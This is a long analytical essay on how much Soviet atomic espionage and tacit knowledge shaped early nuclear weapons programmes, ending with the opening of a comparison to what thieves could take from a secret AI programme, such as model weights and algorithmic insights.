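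The KGB's wartime messages are probably the best evidence on whether Oppenheimer was a spy. Haynes says the KGB tried to approach him from 1941 to 1945, while Moscow berated its officers in America for failing to reach him. Eventually the officers in New York reported that, according to Weinberg, it was pointless to try because Oppenheimer had become hostile. If Oppenheimer had already been sending Moscow reports, as Sudoplatov claimed, Moscow would have had no reason to complain.

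## What did the Soviet programme gain from espionage?

Soviet intelligence never recruited Oppenheimer, but its agents still collected about 10,000 typed pages on the bomb, according to a Soviet estimate cited by Ord. In August 1949 Soviet physicists exploded a close copy of the American device. They had the design almost four years before they had enough plutonium to use it, which limits how much time the design can have saved.

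### From MAUD to implosion

The first important document to reach Moscow was a summary of the MAUD report in the autumn of 1941, almost certainly from Cairncross, according to The New York Review of Books. Ord notes that the Soviets had it at about the same time as the American scientists, perhaps slightly earlier. But it seriously underestimated the cost of making bombs. The British committee thought a plant able to make ten uranium bombs a year would cost $20 million, and the American plants cost more than forty times that.

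When Stalin ordered a study of the bomb a year later, Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, had to find someone to run it. He first asked Pyotr Kapitza, one of the country's best-known physicists, who told him the bomb was a matter for the future, not this war. Molotov then chose Igor Kurchatov, who was 40 and much less famous. Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina (2025), in *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*, take this account from Molotov's recollections. They work at the institute that grew out of Kurchatov's wartime laboratory. The laboratory started with 20 kilograms of uranium, one gram of radium, two lathes and ten apartments.

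Kurchatov began reading the intelligence in late 1942, and by March 1943 it had changed his plans. Soviet physicists had assumed that a reactor would contain uranium mixed evenly with a moderator. They had worked out in 1940 that this would need enriched uranium, so reactors looked hopeless until somebody solved isotope separation. Kurchatov learned from the intelligence that the Americans and British were working on reactors that ran on natural uranium. Soviet physicists then considered uneven arrangements and almost immediately found the lattice, in which lumps of uranium sit at regular intervals inside the moderator. This works better because neutrons can slow down in the moderator, away from the uranium-238 that would otherwise absorb many of them.

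He also learned that such a reactor would make plutonium, and that plutonium could be used in a bomb. On 22 March he wrote to Mikhail Pervukhin, one of the officials supervising the work, that he could see a new direction for the whole uranium problem. He had gone back to the American papers of 1940 on the elements beyond uranium. The Berkeley paper that had angered so many physicists therefore did help a foreign bomb programme, but only three years later, after spies had shown the Soviets why it mattered.

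In the same year, Kurchatov received 237 summaries of secret American papers on isotope separation, reactors, plutonium and the chemistry of uranium. Ord credits them to Perseus, but Perseus didn't exist, so someone else must have supplied them.

By September 1944 Kurchatov had another 3,000 pages to study. On the 29th he complained to Beria that foreign countries had already achieved extremely valuable results, while the Soviet situation remained "completely unsatisfactory". He was most worried about raw materials and isotope separation, and more stolen papers could do little to relieve the lack of uranium.

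Most of the material on the bomb itself came last. Hall had described implosion to his contact in New York in October 1944, but Ord's list of major Soviet gains dates the idea to March 1945. Greenglass's information on the explosive lenses came in September. That month Fuchs told Gold how fast the Americans were producing uranium-235 and plutonium, according to Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root*. In October Beria received a detailed plan of the plutonium bomb for Soviet scientists to duplicate.

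### Why they checked everything

Kurchatov wasn't allowed to tell his colleagues where his ideas came from. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), he proposed promising lines of research and made suggestions in meetings and seminars, and the other physicists then did the work independently. Yulii Khariton, who became the bomb's chief designer, later wrote that intelligence had made Kurchatov one of the best-informed nuclear physicists in the world.

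Kurchatov kept the stolen information from colleagues, who were deriving results that he already had on paper. This protected the spies and gave him an independent check on what they sent, but it must also have wasted some effort. The Soviet programme's own compartmentalisation made the stolen information less useful.

But the Soviets had good reasons to check the intelligence. Beria had long suspected that it was a trap, and the Americans did once mislead the Soviets. During the war the Soviets officially asked for a kilogram of purified uranium under Lend-Lease, the programme through which America supplied its allies. Ord reports that the Americans deliberately sent impure uranium. By 1949 the leaders of the Soviet project also had reason to think they would be shot if the first test failed. Hall's and Fuchs's separate accounts of implosion were reassuring, but people in that position would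 want their own calculations too.

Kovalchuk and colleagues even say that the intelligence would have been useless without calculations and proof from Soviet physicists. They have an institutional reason to make this claim, but it seems mostly right. Even with several years of reactor intelligence, Kurchatov's group had to build, measure and take apart four trial versions of its first reactor in 1946 before the fifth one worked.

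### Feasibility, routes and a design

Espionage gave the Soviet programme evidence that a bomb was feasible, guidance on which routes to follow or drop, and a tested design.

The feasibility of the bomb was perhaps the most valuable secret kept from the Axis, and also the hardest to keep. Kapitza's answer to Molotov shows that an excellent physicist could still think the bomb irrelevant to the war. The MAUD report was evidence against this view, but it was only a committee's opinion. Stalin's government responded with a very small programme. In early 1944 Kurchatov's laboratory had about 100 people, including support staff, while the Manhattan Project's contractors employed more than 100,000.

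After Hiroshima, even a country with no spies could learn from the newspapers that an atomic bomb was possible. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing, the Soviet government set up a Special Committee with authority over all the work, and Kurchatov received almost unlimited powers to organise it. The spies had given Stalin nearly four years' warning before Hiroshima, but he had used little of it.

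Knowing the routes was more useful in practice, though at first it gave Kurchatov more to do. His 1943 plan included reactors moderated with ordinary water, graphite and heavy water, and two methods of separating isotopes. The most important choice, made later, was between graphite and heavy water. Heavy water was attractive to a country short of uranium, because a heavy-water reactor needs only one or two tonnes of uranium and a graphite reactor needs about fifty. Abram Alikhanov, another senior physicist, argued for heavy water, but Kurchatov insisted on graphite. His staff calculated that graphite would produce plutonium on an industrial scale a year earlier, because the Soviet Union had hardly any heavy water. He also knew that graphite had worked in America.

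Intelligence helped much less where Soviet physicists were already strong. For example, they had worked out on their own that a uranium bomb needs fast neutrons, a point the American programme had missed for two years.

Espionage gave the Soviets an implosion design that they knew would work. They couldn't easily have started with the simpler gun-type uranium bomb, because they were short of good ore and would have struggled to separate enough uranium-235. Without spies they might also have lost time on a gun-type plutonium bomb, as Los Alamos did.

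Espionage on the hydrogen bomb shows how much the American test added to the value of this design. In April 1946 Fuchs attended a secret conference at Los Alamos on the "Super", a plan to use an atomic bomb to ignite a cylinder of liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Atomic Archive reports that Soviet intelligence obtained possible plans for it. *The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews, 1990) describes a secret memorandum that Hans Bethe, the wartime head of the Theoretical Division, wrote in 1952. According to the memorandum, calculations in 1950 had shown that igniting the deuterium would take far too much tritium, an even heavier and very expensive form of hydrogen, and that the reaction would probably lose heat too fast to keep going. Bethe concluded that a Soviet programme based on Fuchs's information must have failed in the same way.

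The design that worked, which Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam devised in 1951, depended on compressing the fuel first. Teller thought Bethe was too confident, and that someone could have reached the right idea from the early ones. Bethe was also guessing about what the Soviets had done. Still, nobody had built the Super, so neither Fuchs nor his Soviet contacts could know that the plans were wrong. Hirsch and Mathews suspect that the Soviets learned about compression from the radioactive debris of America's first full hydrogen bomb test, in 1952, which would mean the test revealed more than Fuchs did.

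### The Smyth Report

The Soviets also got a great deal of information without spying, from the Smyth Report. The US Army printed about 1,000 copies for release on 12 August 1945, though some sources date the release to 11 August and others to September, when Princeton University Press published its edition. In the preface, quoted in the physicist Frank von Hippel's *Smyth's Report Drew Secrecy Lines and Was Not Misinformation*, Groves promised all the relevant science that the government could release "without violating the needs of national security".

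Groves thought the technical details were what mattered, and that journalists would soon discover the general outline anyway. His critics thought the outline was worth more, because anyone who followed it would discover the details along the way. The historian Michael Gordin, in *Red Cloud at Dawn*, thinks the critics were more right than wrong. He writes that the Soviets used the Smyth Report as a guide to isotope separation, a checklist of problems to solve, and a textbook for the thousands of engineers and workers whom the state drafted into the project.

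Ord thinks the Smyth Report was of relatively little use to the Soviets, because their spies had already told them most of it. That is probably true for Kurchatov, who already knew most of what it described. The report was probably more useful to the engineers building the factories, because Kurchatov couldn't show them stolen papers but could give them a published book.

The Russian translation was widely available. In *The Gulag Archipelago*, which historians treat with some caution, Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn writes that he read it over two nights in a labour camp and later lectured on it in a Moscow prison. He says that a cellmate, an eminent geneticist who had never heard of the atomic bomb, kept filling in the parts Solzhenitsyn had forgotten.

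The usual story about the deleted sentence on reactor poisoning may be slightly exaggerated. Poisoning happens when some of the fragments left by fission absorb neutrons and slow the chain reaction. According to the deleted sentence, an unexpected effect of this kind had nearly stopped the Hanford reactors from working. In 1948 the American physicist Arnold Kramish found the sentence, word for word, in the Russian translation, although the translators claimed to have used the Princeton edition, which lacked it. He concluded that at least one Soviet expert had studied the report closely and that the effect was no longer a secret.

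The deletion may still have alerted the Soviets, as Ord believes, but Kramish's evidence shows only that they had a copy with the sentence in it. The British government's 1945 edition and a 1947 American government reprint also included the sentence, apparently because nobody had told their printers it was secret, so the Soviets didn't need to compare the two American editions to find it.

### How much time did it save?

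The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) puts the gap between the first American and Soviet tests at 49 months. To work out how much time espionage saved, historians have to estimate how long the gap would have been without it.

In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), Holloway writes that the best estimates have the Soviet Union building a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence about the American one. The start of 1951 was about 65 months after the American test, and the end of 1952 about 89 months. The share of the delay that espionage removed would then be between

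1 − 49/65 ≈ 25% and 1 − 49/89 ≈ 45%

or about a quarter to just under a half. The table does the same sum for other estimates. Richard Rhodes, whose histories of the bomb Ord relies on, puts the saving at two years. Gordin isn't sure that the Soviets saved any time at all.

| Estimate by | Time saved | Share of the delay removed | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holloway | About 16 to 40 months | 25–45% | Soviet physics was strong enough to succeed by 1951 or 1952 |
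| Rhodes | About two years | 33% | The Soviets learned of the plutonium route in March 1943 instead of August 1945 |
| OSTI | At least 12–18 months | 20–27% | The spies sent critical information on the bomb |
| Kovalchuk and colleagues | About a year | 20% | Intelligence guided research and prevented some mistakes |
| Gordin | Possibly none | Possibly 0% | Checking the intelligence took so much work |

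These are all estimates, not measurements. Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that extensive Russian documents came out only after he had finished his book, and that he had wondered whether to wait for them. Kovalchuk and colleagues could use the institute's archive, but their article celebrates the institute's founder, and a low estimate of the spies' contribution leaves more credit for the founder.

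Gordin seems too doubtful that the intelligence saved the Soviets time. Checking a result, even very carefully, is normally easier than finding it. But he also says that the intelligence spared them a great deal of uncertainty, which is harder to dispute. Without the intelligence, they might have been lucky and finished in 1950, or chosen a bad design and finished in 1954.

### Uranium set the pace

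The Soviets learned about plutonium more than two years before the Smyth Report made it public, but for most of that time they had too little uranium to do much with the knowledge, which weakens Rhodes's argument. Ord says they had only a couple of tonnes of uranium in 1943, and a graphite reactor needed about fifty. That July Kurchatov asked for 100 tonnes by the end of 1945. In the spring of 1944 he reported that his laboratory had finished its theoretical research and couldn't move on to practical work without uranium. The government responded by ordering a pilot plant to produce half a tonne of the metal that year.

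The uranium shortage was partly deliberate. By the end of the war, the Americans and British controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade ore. Soviet forces eased the shortage by capturing a stock of uranium in Germany in 1945. Kurchatov estimated that this stock brought the first Soviet plutonium reactor forward by about a year, which is as much time as Kovalchuk and colleagues think the whole espionage effort saved.

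Moscow received the bomb's design in October 1945 but still had to produce the plutonium for it. Kurchatov's first experimental reactor, containing nearly fifty tonnes of uranium, achieved a chain reaction on 25 December 1946. A production reactor in the Urals reached full capacity in June 1948. The plant that extracted its plutonium opened that December, and the one that turned the plutonium into metal opened in February 1949. There was enough for a bomb by the middle of the year, and the test took place in August.

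Fermi's group achieved its chain reaction on 2 December 1942, and the Americans tested a bomb at Trinity 31 months later. The Soviets took 32 months to get from their first reactor to their first test, and were about four years behind the Americans at both points. During their 31 months, the Americans had to discover that the plutonium gun wouldn't work and then develop implosion, while the Soviets had a finished design from the start. If design had been the main obstacle, the Soviets should have been a good deal faster.

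The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the Soviet Union was rebuilding after a devastating war and had to create several industries from scratch. Without the spies, it might have taken much longer. Soviet designers would also have had to discover the plutonium-240 problem themselves, probably rather late, because plutonium from a lightly used reactor contains little of that isotope. If they had noticed it at the end of 1948, when the Urals plant began extracting plutonium, and had then needed a year to develop implosion, as Los Alamos did, they would have tested a bomb around the beginning of 1950. But Los Alamos had exceptional people and had already done some work on implosion, so a Soviet team might well have needed longer.

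On this reasoning, the stolen bomb design saved at least several months, and perhaps a year or more. The value of the reactor secrets is harder to estimate. Smyth published the main ideas in August 1945, so the spies gave Kurchatov an advantage only in the work he did before then. He had started developing the production reactor that spring and chose its design in the summer. The intelligence probably also made Soviet officials more eager to find uranium in Germany, though Soviet physicists had been interested in uranium since before the invasion. Altogether, a saving of one to two years fits these dates better than the top of Holloway's range.

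### The bomb they copied and the one they didn't

OSTI describes the Soviet device tested in 1949 as virtually identical to the one tested at Trinity. Two years later Soviet physicists tested a better bomb. Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog, reports that it weighed half as much as the Nagasaki design and was twice as powerful, at forty kilotons. Its core combined plutonium with uranium-235, so Soviet isotope separation must have been working by then.

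The 1951 bomb suggests that the Soviets had ideas of their own when they copied the American design. According to Gordin, Stalin wanted to follow the American path closely because he thought it was the fastest and most reliable. The copy was heavier and weaker than the 1951 bomb but very likely to work, and Stalin cared more about having a bomb than about its weight. But the later bomb doesn't prove that Soviet physicists could have built one by 1949 without the spies, because by 1951 they had built and tested the American design and had surely learned a lot from it.

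### Korea, the hydrogen bomb and international control

Some historians think the year or two that espionage saved had large political effects. The most dramatic claim is about Korea. In 1948 Stalin refused to support an invasion of the South by Kim Il Sung, North Korea's leader, because he feared that America would intervene. Haynes, Klehr and Vassiliev argue in *Spies* that he agreed in 1950 partly because he thought Soviet nuclear weapons would deter the Americans.

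North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, ten months after the first Soviet nuclear test. If espionage saved the Soviet programme a year or more, Stalin would not otherwise have had a bomb when he approved the invasion. But he had other reasons to feel more confident in 1950, including the communist victory in China the previous autumn. Gordin also thinks Stalin didn't consider nuclear weapons especially important in themselves, though he knew how much they mattered to the Americans. The bomb plausibly affected his decision, but nobody can show that he would have refused again without it.

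The effect of the Fuchs case on America's hydrogen bomb programme is better documented. Fuchs signed his confession in January 1950, and four days later President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue. Six weeks later he approved an all-out programme. Hirsch and Mathews leave open whether Fuchs affected the first decision but say that the case definitely influenced the second. Many Americans feared that Fuchs had given the Soviets a head start on the hydrogen bomb, but what he knew about it was mostly wrong.

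The weakest claim is that spying ruined the chance of international control. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe suggest that the exposure of Alan Nunn May in 1946 may have made governments less willing to hand nuclear weapons to an international body. It can't have helped, since the plans depended on trust and an ally had just been caught stealing secrets. But if Rindzevičiūtė is right that Stalin was very unlikely to accept international control, the plans had little chance even without the Nunn May case.

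## How much can documents convey without experienced people?

Soviet physicists took almost four years to build a bomb from the stolen American design, largely because they had to produce the plutonium first. Some sociologists of science think the physicists were also held back because even a very good description of a bomb leaves out much of what its builders know.

### Skill that nobody writes down

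Michael Polanyi, a chemist who had emigrated to Britain, introduced the idea of tacit knowledge, meaning skill and judgement that people learn by practice and can't easily put into words. Riding a bicycle is the usual example. Polanyi summed up the idea as "we can know more than we can tell". Dennis writes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in an intelligence journal, that Polanyi also had a political motive. He feared state planning of science, and if much scientific knowledge existed only in scientists' heads and hands, officials couldn't take it over.

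Better evidence came from the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory built in 1968 and kept secret for two years. It was fairly small, and someone who had already built one of the simpler versions could build another in a few days. For *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He found nobody who had succeeded using only written sources, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or had taken on somebody who had worked there.

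One reason was that the people who had built the laser didn't know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very precisely. A group that tried to follow this advice found the shape impossible to make. But another British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape, and an American group used aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked. A different British group built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to run, and gave up.

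Collins wrote in his 1985 book *Changing Order* that nobody succeeded in building the laser with help from a "middle man" who had not built one himself. That is a problem for spies, who usually work through couriers. Harry Gold, who carried Klaus Fuchs's papers to New York, couldn't have answered a Soviet engineer's questions about them.

The scientists deliberately held back some of the missing knowledge, so not all of it was tacit. One told Collins that a published article always shows that you have done the work but never tells anyone else enough to do it. Others answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. They could have written down what they withheld, and a spy inside the laboratory could have stolen it. The failure of published articles therefore doesn't show that a complete set of internal documents would have failed too. But Collins also describes a later article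 with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, and one American group began by telephoning its authors to check the tolerances.

In a more extreme case, Russian physicists measured how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire, and Western laboratories repeated the measurements only in 1999, about twenty years later, as Collins (2001) reports in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*. He attributes at least part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge, but the two sides also distrusted each other. *A little knowledge* (2014), a Nature editorial on the case, describes the general importance of tacit knowledge as still unsettled.

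Hands-on experience also matters less as a technique gets older. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work, but now laboratories buy a machine.

### What the bomb designers said

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that nuclear weapons could, in a limited sense, be uninvented, although most people assume this is impossible. If every country stopped designing them for a couple of generations, the experienced designers would die without training successors. Later engineers would still have the documents, but they would have to reinvent much of the work.

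MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence, which MacKenzie reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (1996), starts with how badly the wartime physicists underestimated the job. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought the bomb would be easy to build once there was enough plutonium. In May 1942 Oppenheimer thought that about six theorists could solve the theoretical problems. Three years later the laboratory had around 3,000 technical staff, many of them working on engineering problems that nobody had foreseen. They admit that this doesn't settle how much documents can convey, since the physicists might have lacked written knowledge that metallurgists and engineers already had.

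They also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. By then designers simulated explosions with programs of up to a million lines, but didn't fully trust the results. One said the programs explained 95% of the physics at best and sometimes only half. Designers considered a prediction pretty good if the test came within 25% of the predicted yield. They relied on what they called judgement, a feel for which parts of a program to believe and which small changes to a weapon would matter. They also had to decide whether scratches or nicks in parts were important. At one point, factories sent each laboratory's designers 150 to 200 of these questions a month for each type of weapon.

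New designers acquired this judgement by working beside older ones. The interviewees estimated that a physicist needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer tried to put it all into a secret textbook but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic". Another estimated that America had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty. The number kept falling. Linton Brooks, then head of the government's nuclear security agency, says in Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing* that the people still at the laboratories who had taken a weapon from concept to deployment would fit in one bus.

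Weapon designers had an obvious reason to say all this. Many of them opposed a ban on nuclear tests, and a ban is harder to justify if people can learn the craft only through testing. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the minority who favoured a ban didn't deny the role of judgement either. Neither did the laboratories' computing specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs.

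That is a fair answer, but the designers' experience is limited in another way, because most of them had worked on compact, highly refined weapons in which a small error could ruin the result. One source told MacKenzie and Spinardi that the physics of larger, simpler weapons is "quite forgiving", and a country stealing its first design would probably want one of those.

The early record of Livermore, America's second weapons laboratory, is similarly ambiguous. The laboratory opened in California in 1952, and its cleared staff could read whatever Los Alamos had written. Its first two tests, in 1953, failed. The first was so weak that it left the tower holding the device standing. Dennis treats these failures as an excellent example of documents not being enough. But Livermore had deliberately tried something new instead of copying Los Alamos, so the failures are weak evidence of how well a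 copy would have worked.

### Britain after Los Alamos

Comparing the British and Soviet bomb projects comes close to a natural experiment, because both set out to reproduce the Nagasaki bomb and both relied on Fuchs. The Soviets had his papers, while the British had Fuchs himself and colleagues who had worked with him in New Mexico.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended the wartime cooperation between the United States and Britain. By agreement with the Americans, the British scientists had left their written records at Los Alamos, so they wrote a manual from memory. They hoped it would allow Britain to build the bomb "without all the laborious Los Alamos work". Fuchs was especially helpful. He remembered the project exceptionally well because he had been describing it to the Soviets, and he was the only one who had taken papers home.

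The former Los Alamos scientists could list the bomb's components and explain how it worked. They knew much less about how to make it, because they hadn't worked in every part of the laboratory. They knew a few useful tricks for handling plutonium, but their knowledge of its metallurgy was sketchy, and nobody knew how to make a crucible that could hold the molten metal. They had to repeat experiments because they couldn't remember the detailed numbers. Even with explosives, which the British thought they understood, the castings shrank unevenly.

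In 1944 British planners imagined a postwar atomic research establishment with fewer than 400 staff. By the start of 1952 the programme had over 5,000 non-industrial staff, more than 1,000 of them working on the weapon. The resulting bomb wasn't really a copy. William Penney, who led the work, changed the design in 1950 because the British thought it unsafe for an aircraft to take off with a complete bomb, and his team changed it again in 1951. Dennis says that the Americans had managed assembly in flight during the war, but they did this with the Hiroshima bomb and assembled the Nagasaki bomb on the ground.

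The British government approved the project in January 1947 and carried out the first test off the coast of Australia on 3 October 1952. Britain therefore took nearly six years with the experienced people, compared with about four for the Soviet Union, which had only their papers.

Money and priorities explain much of this. Stalin gave his bomb project whatever it needed, while other British departments resisted releasing skilled staff to Penney. Britain also had to make its own plutonium. Its first production reactor, at Windscale in northern England, started up only in October 1950. The plant did not produce plutonium metal until the spring of 1952, so even perfect documentation could hardly have brought the test forward by more than a few months.

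The supply of plutonium probably set the earliest possible date for Britain's bomb, but Penney's team needed nearly all the time before then to work out what it didn't know. It was still solving problems with the firing circuit and the castings in the last year, and it wasn't confident that the imperfect parts would work until trials with explosives in the summer of 1952. Without the people from Los Alamos, Britain might well have had the plutonium before the rest of the bomb was ready.

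### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 Livermore tested whether a few capable physicists with no access to secrets and no weapons experience could design a bomb from public information. The team stood in for an unnamed "Nth country."

They chose David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their doctorates and had never worked on weapons. Pipkorn left fairly early, and Robert Selden replaced him. The men could use a library and computers but no classified documents. When they wanted the result of an experiment, they described it in writing, and the laboratory's experts worked out a plausible result and sent it back. By the end of 1966 they had a design, after about three person-years of work over two and a half years. Livermore's reviewers found it credible. Dobson later recalled being told that the design would have produced an explosion on the scale of Hiroshima.

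This seems to show that by the 1960s good physicists could work out a basic design without secret documents or experienced designers. MacKenzie and Spinardi mention reports that undergraduates at Princeton and MIT, working with less supervision, drafted roughly feasible designs from unclassified sources.

But Dobson and Selden had an advantage that a real Nth country would lack. The experts who answered their questions had seen real tests, so their answers were accurate, quick and free. A government would have to build the equipment, run the experiment and then decide whether a strange result was a discovery or a mistake.

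The two physicists also never had to make anything, so they didn't have to deal with parts that had the wrong dimensions or contained cracks or bubbles. Britain's team had a good description of a bomb that had already worked, and it still needed hundreds of people to build one. Producing fissile material was the most expensive part of every real programme, and the experiment didn't require it.

Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, changed his mind about how much experience matters. In the 1970s he warned that a very small group with stolen fissile material could build a crude weapon using ordinary equipment. He later signed a more cautious assessment, which said the work would be unlikely to go smoothly without people experienced in the particular techniques. MacKenzie and Spinardi prefer the later view but admit that nobody can rule out the earlier one.

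### Khan and Qian

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, brought both documents and experience to Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme. From 1972 to 1975 he worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges to separate the isotopes. He translated technical papers, saw the equipment and learned which companies supplied the parts. He then went home with copies of the designs and soon took charge of the programme.

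Centrifuges show how much difference know-how can make. Ord describes how American, British and Soviet teams all tried them during the war and abandoned them. Small groups in the Soviet Union and America later got them to work with fairly minor changes, and they were about fifty times as efficient as the other methods. Khan therefore brought Pakistan a solution that all three countries had failed to find during the war.

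Pakistan reportedly got its weapon design from China, which gave it blueprints for a bomb that China had already tested. Dennis, relying on news reports, dates this gift to 1982 and thinks it did little to speed Pakistan up. American officials quoted by MacKenzie and Spinardi said the Pakistanis still needed several years to master the design. One official compared it to a cookbook, which doesn't guarantee that your first cake will come out right.

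The centrifuges came with an experienced person, Khan, who could say which supplier to call and recognise a part that looked wrong. The blueprints came without such a person and couldn't help with either task. But the enrichment plant took years as well, so the two cases are not a simple contrast between success and failure.

The American government itself sent Qian Xuesen's expertise abroad. Qian was a Chinese-born aerodynamicist who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and advised the American military on rockets. In 1950 the authorities withdrew his security clearance because they suspected he had been a communist in the 1930s, an accusation he denied. When he tried to leave for China, they detained him and kept him in the country for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. He finally left in 1955, during negotiations over Americans held in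 China, and became the leading figure in China's missile programme. China fired a missile with a nuclear warhead in 1966 and launched a satellite in 1970.

Qian had help from thousands of engineers and from the Soviet Union, which supplied China with missiles to copy in the late 1950s. The secrets he knew in 1950 were old by then, but after the five-year wait he could still judge which projects were worth attempting and train people to carry them out.

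Even if Qian was a spy, the government could have taken away his access to secret work without driving him out. The Army had done this during the war with Clarence Hiskey, a Chicago chemist it sent to rural Canada. Expelling a suspect makes sense only if he knows little that a rival could use, and Qian was one of the best rocket scientists in the world.

### Does it only cause delay?

Countries without experienced people still built bombs. The Soviet Union did so despite serious difficulties, and its scientists rebuilt the missing skills as they worked. When Yulii Khariton asked for 70 people to staff the Soviet weapons laboratory, officials wondered why he needed so many. He ended up needing many times that number, including General Nikolai Dukhov, an experienced mechanical engineer who arrived in 1948 because the physicists were amateurs at production.

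The table uses MacKenzie and Spinardi's dates, except that Britain's time runs from January 1947 to October 1952.

| Country | Work began | First test | Time taken | Had people who had designed a bomb? | Tried to copy one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | About 3 years | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | About 4 years | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | Nearly 6 years | Yes | Yes |
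| France | 1955 | 1960 | About 5 years | No | No |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | About 9 years | No | No |

All five countries succeeded with their first test, which is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the theory. If a bomb depended mainly on skills that only experienced designers have, some of the beginners should have failed. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this, but point out that every later programme took longer than the original one. That is weak evidence for the theory, because no other country spent as freely as wartime America and all of them had to produce fissile material first. They themselves say that nobody can work out how long the design work alone took.

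China probably had the least outside help with its weapon. The Soviet Union promised it a prototype bomb in 1957 but never delivered it. Soviet weapon designers came to advise the Chinese, who remembered them as "mute monks who would read but not speak". The advisers shredded their papers when they left in 1960, but the Chinese found useful data in the pieces.

Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge is unlikely to stop a programme, but makes it slower and more expensive and causes more early failures. That fits the record well. The objection is right about a large, determined state, though a delay can help the country whose secrets were stolen if it uses the time. A poorer or less patient government may give up or lose its chance before it has learned enough from its mistakes.

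### What a recipient needs

Iraq still had no bomb by the Gulf War of 1991, and MacKenzie and Spinardi partly blame a shortage of skilled staff, both for enriching uranium and for designing the weapon. The government had funded a high-priority programme since the mid-1970s. Its scientists searched the open literature thoroughly and obtained computer programs relevant to weapons, and it bought specialised equipment from companies in Germany, America, Japan and elsewhere. Israel's bombing of Iraq's reactor in 1981 also accounts for part of the delay. But the weapon design had problems too, and an inspector who studied the plans implied that the device might go off if it fell off a desk.

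Stolen documents are of little use unless the recipient has people with experience in neighbouring fields. For a bomb, these fields include metallurgy, explosives and electronics, and a civilian nuclear industry can train some of the people needed. They can tell which pages matter and notice what the author left out. The recipient also needs materials and equipment for experiments, and enough money and time to fail at first. Access to the source helps a great deal, because a reader who gets stuck can ask questions. The Soviets could sometimes question Fuchs through his couriers, though an answer might take months.

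Libya had very little of this. It bought centrifuge parts and weapon drawings from Khan's network, which Dennis says had apparently promised it a complete system. When Libya gave up its programme in December 2003, it told international inspectors that it had nobody qualified to evaluate the drawings.

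## What could be taken from a secret AI programme, and how hard would it be?

Much of what an AI programme produces would be useless to a recipient without skilled staff and the right equipment, as Libya's bomb drawings were. A finished model is the main exception, because another organisation with suitable chips could run it soon after copying it.

### What there is to take

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, explains that model weights are easier to guard than ideas because a developer can keep the weights on a few secure servers, while algorithmic insights turn up in code, documents, messages and people's memories, often all at once. The table covers both, and four other things a thief might want.

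| Asset | Form | Who holds it | What a thief would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A very large set of files | Few people need to read them directly | Chips and software to run the model |
| Training code | Often tens of thousands of lines, plus settings | Many engineers | Compute, data, and staff who can adapt it to other machines |
| Training data | Huge collections of text and other material, plus smaller sets of worked examples and ratings | Data teams and some contractors | Compute and a good training method |
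| Algorithmic insights | Anything from a sentence to a long recipe | Researchers, and the engineers who apply their ideas | Compute, data and capable engineers |
| Know-how | Experience and judgement | Each experienced employee has some of it | The person, or time to learn the same things |
| Chip designs | Design files and specifications | Hardware teams and manufacturers | A factory that can make advanced chips |

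Stolen weights give a thief a working model at once, but a stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. For this reason, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some insights are worth more than any single set of weights. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training favours the kind they prefer. A rival that had learned of this method before publication could have used it on each new model it built.

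The same example shows that an insight can be of little use on its own. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the basic method in 2017, but OpenAI didn't describe using it to make large language models follow instructions until nearly five years later. Anyone could have read the paper in the meantime, but they also needed a large model and a reason to think the method was worth trying on it.

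The assets also overlap. Weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them, and a training recipe may exist in code, in an internal document and in the memory of the person who wrote it. Outsiders can sometimes work out an insight from a product. For instance, once a company sells a model that reasons step by step before answering, its competitors know that such a model is possible.

### A terabyte and a conversation

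Weights take up far more space than anything the Soviet spies carried. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) gives that model 1.05 trillion parameters, the numbers set in training. At one byte each, they come to

1.05 × 10¹² × 1 byte = 1.05 terabytes

The Soviets collected about 10,000 typed pages on the bomb. If a page holds 2,600 characters, the collection is about 26 megabytes, and the weights are about 40,000 times as large. The table shows how long each would take to send over a fast connection and a slow one, with a short written insight for comparison.

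| What is sent | Size | At one gigabit a second | At one megabyte a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | 1.05 terabytes | 2.3 hours | 12 days |
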